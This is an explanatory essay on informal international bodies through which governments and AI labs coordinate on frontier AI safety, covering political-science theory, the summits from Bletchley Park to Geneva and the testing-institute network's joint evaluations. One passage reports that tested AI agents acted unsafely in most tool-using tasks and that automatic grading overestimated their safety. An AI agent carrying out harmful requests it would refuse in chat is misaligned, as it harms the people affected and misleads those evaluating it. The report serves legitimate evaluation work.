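# Informal international bodies through which governments and AI labs coordinate on frontier AI safety

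## What is an informal coordination body, and why would governments and labs use one?

An informal coordination body is a group of governments, sometimes joined by companies, that meets repeatedly for a shared purpose but has no treaty, no legal personality and no power to bind its members. The best-known example is the G7, in which the leaders of seven rich democracies meet every year. It has no charter or headquarters, and the country that holds the chair organises the meetings. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is a formal organisation. States ratified a treaty to create it, and it has a secretariat of permanent staff who keep its records, draft its papers and follow up its decisions.

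Governments have dealt with the risks of frontier AI mostly through informal bodies. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, currently the largest models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that counts as frontier this year will probably not count in two years. A lab is a company that develops frontier models, and its home government is the one with legal authority over the place where it is based. OpenAI's home government, for example, is the United States. Several governments also run testing institutes, which are public bodies that evaluate frontier models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. These institutes have their own informal body, which they started as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since December 2025 its name has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

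Political scientists use a stricter definition. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states that rests on explicitly shared expectations without a treaty and meets recurrently without a secretariat. These criteria are all matters of degree, and they list 235 borderline cases. Much of what governments do about AI falls outside this definition. A channel between Washington and Beijing doesn't qualify because it has only two members, and a network of technical officials doesn't qualify because its members cannot make political commitments for their states. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 may not qualify either. An earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal 2011), separates conference series from informal organisations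 because people attend conferences as invited guests, not as members.

Diplomats have their own vocabulary for the people and channels involved.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact group | A small, self-selected set of governments that meets on one problem and speaks to the parties concerned, with no founding treaty | The group that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany formed in 1994 over the war in Bosnia |
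| Envoy | An official whom a leader or minister names to negotiate on one subject outside the ordinary ministry chain | John Kerry, the US president's climate envoy from 2021 to 2024 |
| Sherpa | The personal representative who prepares a summit text for a head of government | The G7 sherpas, who settle most of a communiqué before the leaders arrive |
| Track 1 | Talks among officials | The US–China government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 |
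| Track 1.5 | Talks among officials and private experts together | The US–China cyber-security dialogue that a Washington think tank and a Beijing institute began in 2009 |
| Track 2 | Talks among private experts only | The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons |

The tracks differ mainly in what a participant's remarks commit anyone to. An official at a Track 1 meeting speaks for a government, so a ministry reviews the remarks beforehand. A professor at a Track 2 meeting can try out an idea that no government is ready to endorse, because the professor doesn't represent anyone else.

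### Why frontier AI creates a demand for coordination

Private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. A government that wants to know whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen has to ask the company or persuade it to let government testers in. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles, each at least knew its own arsenal, but a government may negotiate over frontier models without having examined the ones its own companies have built.

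Ignorance of this kind is a familiar problem in other fields. In *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) coded nearly 200 treaties to see how they handle information, and he notes that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. States hesitate to restrain themselves if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same.

Models also cross borders. Customers reach them over the internet, and anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can copy them to another country in hours. The lab's home government can regulate it, but people elsewhere may bear the harm. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a Geneva Graduate Institute research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, reports the view that purely national regulation is inefficient for this reason and because transnational firms dominate the research.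 A government that restrains its labs when no other government follows may also give up a lead and get little safety in return.

Speed is another reason to use an informal body. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, set up a committee in September 2019 to study the idea of what Ebner and colleagues describe as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and each signatory still had to ratify it. In about the same five years, OpenAI went from GPT-2, which could not keep a story coherent for a page, to o1, which could solve competition mathematics problems. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If negotiators had wanted to specify which dangerous capabilities a lab must test for, and at what threshold, they would have had to rewrite the list several times before the treaty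 opened for signature.

Demand for coordination does not by itself produce a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. They also think existing institutions, including the United Nations with its new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, are too slow and have too little technical capacity and enforcement power. They are nearly as critical of informal efforts, arguing that better-designed summits cannot resolve a fundamental misalignment of interests. Whether they are right depends on the kind of problem governments face, because some problems require only that governments want to reach the same outcome, while others require much closer alignment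 of interests.

### What states gain by staying informal

The classic account of why states use informal agreements is *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), by the political scientist Charles Lipson. It argues that treaties do not bind the way contracts do. A court can make a supplier pay for breaking a contract, but no court can enforce a treaty with comparable force, so treaties, like informal agreements, last only as long as the parties find them worth keeping. According to Lipson, treaties make promises more credible by staking national reputation on them. Informal agreements stake less reputation, and states choose them for that reason when they want to avoid a visible national pledge, escape the politics of ratification, move quickly and quietly, or keep the freedom to change the terms later.

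His most striking example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the two superpowers settled by informal agreement. As part of the bargain, the United States privately assured the Soviet Union that it would remove its missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have taken months and would have put that clause in front of the Senate and the Turkish government. The example shows that governments use informal agreements for important matters too.

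In Vabulas and Snidal's dataset, 32 per cent of informal organisations deal mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones. They attribute the gap to autonomy and secrecy. States guard their freedom of action most closely where survival is at stake, and an informal body usually has no formal votes to record and need not leave a paper trail. Frontier AI also requires confidentiality, for two reasons. A detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack is a lab's commercial secret, and it is also a set of instructions for carrying one out.

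Informal bodies can also include companies. The parties to a treaty are states, but Vabulas and Snidal allow that private firms may take part in an informal organisation as observers or even members, as long as states remain the primary members. This may matter more than speed for frontier AI safety, because the labs hold most of the data.

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) distinguishes two reasons a state may break a rule. It may want to cheat while others comply, or it may think the rule is out of date and hope that others will follow it to a better one. Non-binding rules make both easier, so the paper argues that states should prefer them when the gain from updating a rule quickly outweighs the loss from extra cheating. A testing threshold for AI models is a very good candidate for a non-binding rule because it could be obsolete within a year. But only a state that others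 tend to follow can update a rule by breaking it, so in practice this flexibility favours powerful states.

Guzman and Meyer's second argument is that punishment between states mostly destroys value, because the offender's reputation suffers and its partner does not gain what the offender lost. When a court orders damages, by contrast, money moves from one party to the other and the pair together lose nothing. In an invented example, a breach causes two governments a combined loss of 4. Under an informal deal, the chance of a breach is 30 per cent and the punishment adds a loss of 1. Under a treaty, the chance falls to 20 per cent but the punishment adds a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the informal deal and 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for the treaty, so the treaty leaves the pair worse off even though it prevents more breaches.

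Guzman and Meyer argue that avoiding ratification matters less than people often suppose. Authoritarian governments have no legislature that could block a treaty, and a British-style cabinet controls its parliament. An American president can choose among a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate, an agreement that needs a simple majority in both houses, and an executive agreement that needs no vote. Their correction to the general theory is fair, but it applies less to frontier AI because the United States, where a formal treaty is hardest to ratify, is also home to many of the leading labs.

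Informal bodies can set precise rules. Kenneth Abbott, Snidal and other scholars classify international rules on separate dimensions: how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority states give a third party to interpret or apply them. Vabulas and Snidal place informal organisations towards the low end of these dimensions, but a rule can rank high on one and low on the others. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states that limits the spread of missile technology, imposes no legal obligations, yet its members are expected to follow a common export policy for a tightly specified list of equipment. A group of testing institutes could similarly agree on a protocol that specifies every prompt, without legally requiring any member to use it.

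A group can make decisions without a secretariat. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, distinguish pooling, in which states make decisions together, from delegation, in which they authorise an international body to act. Members of an informal body can pool without delegating. They agree on a course of action, which each member may or may not then carry out at home.

### What informality costs

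Informal agreements are easier to leave, partly for the same reason they are quicker to make, which is that fewer people are involved. Ratification draws in legislators, ministries and interest groups. This slows it down, but people who have fought for an agreement have a reason to defend it. A deal two leaders make by telephone has no such group behind it. Each side also learns little about how much support the deal has in the other's country, so it sensibly relies on the deal less.

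An informal body also has little institutional memory. It has no permanent staff, so the record of what members promised stays in the files of whichever officials attended, and those officials change jobs. Governments knowingly accept this weakness to protect their own control, since, as Vabulas and Snidal explain, a secretariat with any permanence can acquire some independence.

The third drawback affects governments that are not members. Informal organisations have 24 members on average, compared with 37 for formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal count between 47 and 59 informal organisations for each G8 country (the G7 and Russia), but only between five and ten for the least connected states, which include small African countries and Caribbean and Pacific islands. Their earlier draft describes how G8 members used the group to build consensus before a session of the International Monetary Fund,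 where other countries were presented with the result. Most countries use frontier models but host no lab, so they are likely to encounter AI rules in the same way, after others have agreed on them.

States may also choose informality for reasons unrelated to whether it suits the problem. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that they may do so because domestic constraints put a formal body out of reach, or because their negotiators are fairly independent and want to stay so. When states disagree about how formal a body should be, power helps to decide whose preference prevails. If Roger is right, the spread of informal AI bodies is not evidence that they are well designed for AI, because their form may only reflect what the strongest participant was willing to attend.

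However it comes about, the form has become common. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count 27 informal intergovernmental organisations in 1990 and over 140 now, a period in which formal ones went from 320 to only 340. The fuller dataset has 149, beginning with the Concert of Europe, the great powers' arrangement for managing the continent after Napoleon. Vabulas and Snidal traced what became of them:

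| Fate by 2017 | Number |
|---|---|
| Continuing without treaty or secretariat | 94 |
| Gained a treaty | 4 |
| Gained a permanent secretariat | 21 |
| Gained both | 11 |
| Died without replacement | 19 |

Thirteen per cent of the informal organisations had died, against 34 per cent of formal ones, even though informal organisations have no staff to defend them. Those that continued unchanged were 19 years old on average. The comparison somewhat overstates their durability, because informal organisations are younger and have had less time to fail. They were also generally counted as dead only after ten years without activity; with a five-year rule, the figure rises to 18 per cent. Obscure groups that met twice and dissolved may be missing from the data because they left too little trace. The figures also don't measure whether members did what they had promised.

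Only 11 of the 149 informal groups in the table acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, though many people hope that an informal group on AI will grow into a proper institution. Full formalisation took over 20 years on average. About 11 of those years come from one case, the Inter-American system, which took 122 years to become the Organization of American States. Even without it, the wait was usually long compared with the pace of AI development.

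### An illustration: two games between governments

The drawbacks and benefits above apply to informal agreements in general, but whether a particular one will hold depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. Two small games illustrate this, using invented payoffs in which higher numbers are better.

In the first game, governments A and B each choose a standard for testing frontier models. Each prefers its own standard, but both mainly want to match so that a lab can run one set of tests for both markets. If both use A's standard, A gets a payoff of 3 and B gets 2. If both use B's, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If they differ, each gets 0.

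Suppose A and B announce that they will use A's standard. B would have preferred its own, but its payoff would drop from 2 to 0 if it used a different one from A. A has no reason to switch either, so a treaty would add nothing to compliance. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Guzman and Meyer give the example of choosing an Olympic host city, where the losing cities do not stage rival games once the committee has chosen.

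Talking helps a good deal here, because without it the governments have to guess what the other will choose. In the equilibrium where each chooses its own standard three times in five, they match only 48 per cent of the time and each gets 1.2 on average, which is less than even the disappointed side gets from an agreement. In such a case, an informal body has to pick a standard and make sure that everyone has heard which one it is.

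In the second game, each government decides whether to have its lab delay a risky release. If both delay, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one delays, it gets 0 and the other gets 4.

Now an announcement changes nothing. If B delays, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both delayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two leaders sincerely agree to delay, each still has a reason to break the agreement.

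Cooperation is easier to sustain if the governments face the same choice repeatedly. They can agree to delay release in every round until either detects a defection, after which both release in every round from then on. Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ and the detection lag k. δ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much a payoff in the next round is worth today, and k is the number of rounds a defector benefits before the other side finds out.

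A government that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A government that breaks it gets 4 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that, worth [4(1 − δ^k) + δ^k]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^k, which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 1/3. The longer detection takes, the more patient the governments have to be:

| Rounds before detection (k) | Lowest discount factor at which cooperation holds |
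|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If a broken promise is detected after one round, even a government that values the next round at a third of the present one will keep its word. If detection takes four rounds, the government must value the next round at about three-quarters of the present one. Only the speed of detection differs between the two cases, and neither involves a court or a power to fine. A body that only helps its members learn sooner what the others are doing can therefore lead them to keep promises they would otherwise break. This is the strongest theoretical argument for sharing information through a group that cannot enforce anything.

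President Carter signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, SALT II, in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration later announced that it would not seek ratification either. Guzman and Meyer recount that the United States and the Soviet Union still observed the limits for several years, each on condition that the other did. Each could count much of the other's missile force by satellite, so k was small. Frontier AI has no good equivalent, because satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what the model inside can do.

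The information has to come from people close to the models, so the labs have to be involved. Ebner and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts and found that incident reporting and shared risk classifications were among the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation, partly because neither requires anyone to hand over sensitive details. A shared classification solves a coordination game. Incident reporting can shorten k, but only up to a point, because a government or lab that is secretly breaking an agreement will not report it. Reports from testing institutes with their own access, or from a lab's employees or customers, are more useful for detecting such violations. The same experts ranked companies lowest of all the actors they were asked about, largely because of profit motives and a lack of transparency and accountability, so a lab's unsupported word may not shorten k by much.

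The model understates the difficulty of sustaining cooperation in several ways. In the model, governments expect the game to continue. If they think one side may soon win a lead that nobody can reverse, they give future payoffs less weight and δ falls. A bigger prize also makes defection more tempting. If the payoff for defecting rises from 4 to 5, the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/2, and the threshold for δ at k = 4 rises from 0.76 to 0.84. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the US–China contest in roughly these terms, as a race for a strategic advantage that the loser could not match.

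False alarms are another difficulty, because ending cooperation for good is a harsh punishment, and if the evidence is poor it will sometimes fall on a government that did nothing wrong. Faster information helps only if it is also accurate. The threat to stop cooperating is believable between two players, but Guzman and Meyer note that members of a large group are unlikely to end an agreement because one small member broke it. This counts in favour of small groups, which conflicts with the complaint about exclusion.

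Guzman and Meyer suggest that states which believe they face a coordination game may still want a treaty, in case it turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma or becomes one. Testing standards for frontier models could easily become one. While the tests are used only to describe models, every government gains by using the same ones. But if failing a test would keep a lab's product off the market while a foreign rival sells its own, the lab's home government has a reason to interpret the result generously.

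## Who sets the agenda when there is no charter or secretariat?

Before governments can agree on a testing standard or promise to delay a release, someone has to put the subject on the agenda. In a formal organisation, the founding treaty limits what members discuss, the secretariat drafts the agenda, and rules of procedure let every member add items. An informal body has none of these, so the government hosting the next meeting does most of the work of setting the agenda and has most of the influence over it.

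The main example in AI is the series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since then, and Switzerland will host in June 2027. The summits' subject has changed with almost every host.

### How a host turns an idea into a signed text

The host begins by choosing a theme and a guest list. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss cabinet announced the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" ten months before the event, named the lead ministry, and promised that sponsors' money would not influence the agenda. It did not need another government's approval. The guest list matters as much as the theme because it determines who can object later. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister in 2023, invited China to the Bletchley summit over objections from within his own party, and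 China signed the declaration.

Envoys then ask other governments what they want from the meeting and what they could not accept. For Geneva, the Swiss began with outside experts. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) describes a session on 1 April at which two Swiss ambassadors, Thomas Schneider and Markus Reubi, asked around 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society about the summit's aims. ICT4Peace, the Swiss foundation that organised the session, had also received 55 written submissions by the time it published its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), which summarises them without attributing any comment to a named person. This stage favours the envoy, who hears everyone's answers while each participant knows only its own. It also favours governments with specialist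 AI staff, who can reply early and in detail.

The host next writes down what it thinks others will accept, often as a non-paper, an unsigned discussion draft that no government has to acknowledge as its own. The host can drop the non-paper without embarrassment if the reaction is bad, or turn it into an official draft if the reaction is good. The drafter has an advantage because other governments must argue for each change. Before the New Delhi summit, officials in Brussels sent a revised draft to an EU working party on telecommunications. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has a blank where the number of participating countries should go. The opening lines of the final version, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published under the same title, are almost identical but omit the number altogether.

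Negotiators put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. Suppose a draft reads "governments will [adopt] [explore] common thresholds for [safety] testing". One delegation wants "adopt", another will accept only "explore", and a third wants to delete "safety". If the host wants everyone to sign, the most reluctant delegation has the most power, and the final text usually uses the milder word.

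A phrase is harder to keep in a text when more governments must accept it. Suppose that each government independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing a given phrase, and that one refusal is enough to remove it. The phrase would survive 82 per cent of the time among 10 governments, 56 per cent among 29 and 17 per cent among 88. The network of testing institutes has 10 members, 29 governments attended Bletchley, and about 88 countries and organisations signed at New Delhi. In practice, allies tend to dislike the same phrases, so the true decline is probably less steep.

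Many diplomatic bodies treat silence as consent when concluding a negotiation. The chair circulates a final text with a deadline, and the text passes if nobody objects in time. The UN General Assembly used this procedure in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, and gave members at least 72 hours. The procedure helps the drafter, because an objector has to come forward and take the blame for delay. It is hard on a small foreign ministry that must consult several departments in three days.

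At the AI summits, a government can also decline to sign a text without blocking it, so the host has to collect signatures. India delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to gather more. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said more than 70 governments had signed and he hoped to pass 80, as eNCA reported in *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He would not tell reporters what was in the text. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the total as 86 countries and two international organisations, while New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later put it at 91.

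There is no election for the next summit host. In practice the sitting host and a willing successor decide between them, which limits the choice to governments that want the job and can pay for it. Switzerland offered to host in January 2026, after preparing the bid closely with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Three weeks later the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced at a working session in New Delhi that Geneva was ready. He added that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). India had co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

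### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Title | Organisers | Who came | Who did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, representatives of the British prime minister | 28 countries, the EU and a small group of companies and researchers | None of the governments present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | The South Korean and British technology ministers, Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan | A similar group, mostly ministers | China |
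| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy | Participants from over 100 countries | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry | Some 300,000 people, including the public | No leading AI power |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN | – | – |

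The Bletchley summit had a narrow purpose. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists the summit's aims as firmer science about frontier risks, a place for companies to present and improve their safety rules, and progress towards international cooperation on those risks. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The agenda had already begun to widen at Seoul six months later, where the declaration listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The think tank Brookings, in *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), found that the declaration included little on next steps for the two new themes. Most practical results still concerned safety, including company pledges and a plan for a network of testing institutes. China attended but did not sign. Brookings calls the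 reason unclear and suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join arrangements it saw as centred on the West.

In Paris, safety became one subject among many. Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. The final statement, which Digital Watch published as *AI Action Summit*, lists safety alongside sustainable development, innovation and international law, and also covers energy use and the job market. In the Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, a columnist complained that safety was hard to find in the 799-word text.

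The United States and Britain both refused to sign, apparently for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and he warned against heavy regulation. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance (Taipei Times, 2025) and did not go far enough on national security (*Paris AI Summit summary*, by the computer scientist Ali Knott).

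The New Delhi summit was larger still. Krishnan described its openness as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India organised the work under three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this structure as moving AI's real-world impact to the centre of the discussion. This time the United States, Britain, China and Russia all signed the summit's declaration.

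According to Daily Sabah, the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. In the same week, White House official Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as TIME reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it created no such governance.

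The wording may also have helped. The consultancy DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), points out that the final text omitted the word "inclusivity", renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" and won the EU's support for only some provisions. Almost everyone signed it. France had kept "inclusive and sustainable" in the title of the Paris statement and lost two signatures, including that of the United States. This is only a correlation, but it fits the practice of bracketing disputed wording until negotiators agree on it or drop it.

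### Did the hosts change the subject?

A simple explanation for the drift is that each host rebranded the summit to suit itself. France wanted investment, and India wanted to show the world its engineers and its AI strategy. The dates give this some support. The Brookings article on Bletchley and Seoul, published before the American election of November 2024, already calls the Paris meeting the AI *Action* Summit, so Donald Trump's return to office cannot explain the title.

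But governments also dropped "safety" from the names of bodies that weren't organizing a summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the week of the Paris summit. The Trump administration then made two similar changes, neither of which involved India. It turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months after the summit. About a year later it removed "safety" from the name of the institute's consortium of companies and universities, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

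The guest list is a third possible cause. In 2026 the United Nations received over 1,500 written submissions in a consultation before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments host no frontier lab and worry about being left behind. A summit that invites a hundred of them will probably spend more time on access to AI than one that invites 28, regardless of who chairs it.

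France helps separate these causes because the host stays the same while the date changes. In November 2026, 21 months after the Action Summit, France joined eight other governments and nine companies in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on the Dutch government's website. The declaration covers loss of control, emergency shutdowns, incident reporting and independent evaluation, all closer to Bletchley than to the earlier Paris statement. The host alone therefore did not determine the subject. But the list of signatories was also far shorter, so the comparison cannot show whether the date or the length of the list made the difference.

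Two weeks later, Barbados, which has no frontier lab, hosted a special summit on AI safety with the United Nations, the international body with the broadest membership. The secretary-general, António Guterres, cited recent outages and cyberattacks as well as warnings from AI developers, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The summit suggests that a wide membership does not always push safety aside. There are too few cases to be sure, but politics and events seem to have decided the agenda's general direction, while the hosts influenced how early each shift came and how it was described.

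The Geneva summit in June 2027 has two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes this framework as open enough to accommodate new developments. A Swiss minister has also said he wants stable processes for international dialogue on AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). One proposal, discussed in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, would split the summit series into one track for frontier safety and another for the wider public interest. The two subjects would then no longer compete for the same declaration, but governments would have a second guest list to dispute.

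### The report that each host inherits

The Bletchley participants commissioned a scientific review of what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the available safeguards work. This became the International AI Safety Report, which a new host could not easily rewrite. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, has chaired it from the start, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN.

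An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition just before Paris and the second just before New Delhi. The report kept the same chair as the host changed, and a permanent staff at the UK's AI Security Institute ran its secretariat throughout, which made it the most stable part of the informal summit series.

Brookings compares the International AI Safety Report's approach to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, but warns that AI changes much faster than the climate. Bengio's team responded by publishing two shorter updates in late 2025, between the full editions. The report describes evidence without recommending policy, so governments that disagree about regulation can more easily keep supporting it.

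A summit host can still ignore the International AI Safety Report. Knott found no mention of it in the Paris statement, although the first full edition had appeared less than two weeks earlier. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, said the summit should at least have addressed the concerns it raised. Tegmark and other critics could use the report as a fixed standard for judging the French text, but France didn't have to adopt any of it.

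The report's influence may be slower. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in which participants saw international meetings converging on a similar list of AI risks, partly because of this report and the first report of the UN's scientific panel. Both reports identify gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system. But Bengio chairs one of the bodies that produced them and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two wholly separate reviews.

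### The network of testing institutes

The plan ministers made at Seoul for a network of testing institutes has lasted better than the summits' safety agenda. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent there in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and said only that cooperation "may include" work such as joint research, sharing best practice and exchanging evaluations.

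Germany and Italy had signed but were not among the initial members, and the American government announced in September that Kenya would be an initial member even though it had not signed. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network NAAIMES, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". Britain became coordinator, which involves supporting the members and guiding their work on shared methods, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The new name matched the language of the US administration's AI plan, which had called for a "measurement science" that would promote AI development. All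 ten members, including the United States, remained in the network.

The network's most substantial early work was a series of three joint tests.

| Joint test | Leaders | What they tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One Meta model, on general knowledge, invented facts and several languages | Small differences in method can change the results a lot |
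| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Two models in ten languages, on five kinds of harmful or improper request | Safeguards vary between languages, and automatic grading needs human checks |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), Britain (cyber-security) | AI agents, with four models in one strand and two in the other | Agents behaved less safely than chatbots, and the test setup can hide what they can do |

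The February exercise aimed to develop a better, shared way to test whether models follow safety rules in many languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This is a good use of a network because Kenya's officials can judge answers in Kiswahili and Japan's can judge them in Japanese, while few institutes could do both.

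The third exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, was the largest of the three. It tested agents, which are models that plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. The Singapore-led strand had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Farsi. Two models acted as agents, and two others read the record of each agent's actions and graded whether they were safe. People who knew each language then checked the grades.

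In English, the agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of cases. The best result in any language was about 57 per cent for one model and 35 per cent for the other. The best results in the earlier test of ordinary conversation were about 99 per cent. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two exercises used different models and topics and the newer dataset was small. Still, the drop suggests that a model that refuses a bad request in a chat may carry one out when it has tools.

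The two automatic judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human graders about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, and in most languages they were more lenient than the humans. A government that relied on automatic grading would therefore tend to overestimate an agent's safety.

In the cyber-security strand, Britain, Australia and the EU ran two models through two public sets of hacking exercises. They began with identical settings and then changed one at a time. Doubling the number of tokens (small chunks of text) that an agent could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other.

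The testers also found bugs in their own software, which the agents had run into on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, and a stronger model might have worked around the bugs, but the test may have understated what these agents could do. Two governments could test the same model, reach different conclusions about how dangerous it was, and suspect each other of bad faith when the only difference was a setting or a bug. Shared testing methods make such misunderstandings less likely.

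The network then turned what it had learned into its first best-practice document, which it had just completed when it met in Seoul in July 2026 alongside a large machine-learning conference. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how outside evaluators should define a test's purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. Members plan to work on agents next.

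### Why the narrow agenda lasted, and what it gave up

The institutes mostly face a coordination game, because none loses a market or a military advantage by agreeing on what temperature to set when testing a model. It is also much easier to satisfy ten members than 88, and their work doesn't need a declaration that a president might refuse to sign. The network can run cheaply because its staff are public employees who would be testing models in their own countries anyway, and when it meets beside a scientific conference, many of the relevant people are already in town.

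It helped that the agenda could stay the same when the vocabulary changed. An official who thinks "AI safety" is an excuse for regulation can still support accurate measurement. This is harder at a summit whose main product is a declaration, because governments there are negotiating mostly over the wording.

The network has survived by avoiding the hardest questions. Brookings argued in 2024 that the institutes would improve safety only if governments agreed on risk thresholds as well as testing methods. The 2026 guidance is about methods. A threshold would define when a model is too dangerous to release, which would bring back the conflict of interest that a shared test procedure avoids.

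The third joint test also kept the models anonymous. UK AISI calls them A to F and says the exercise was mainly about method, not the models' capabilities. Anonymity probably makes it easier for officials to publish awkward results, but a hospital or a bank choosing an agent cannot tell from the exercise which product failed more than half the time.

A country can also remain a member without taking part in everything. UK AISI's list of participants in the third test includes nine of the ten members, all but the United States. Japan AISI counted ten countries across the second and third tests, so the record is not entirely clear. China has never been a member. The methods may be sound, but the United States and China, whose labs matter most, are the least committed to using them together.

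The Paris Declaration of November 2026 would give the network more to do. Its signatories recognised that NAAIMES can help make evaluations comparable and available to more countries, and they agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed it.

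## What did leaders and labs agree in 2026 without a treaty?

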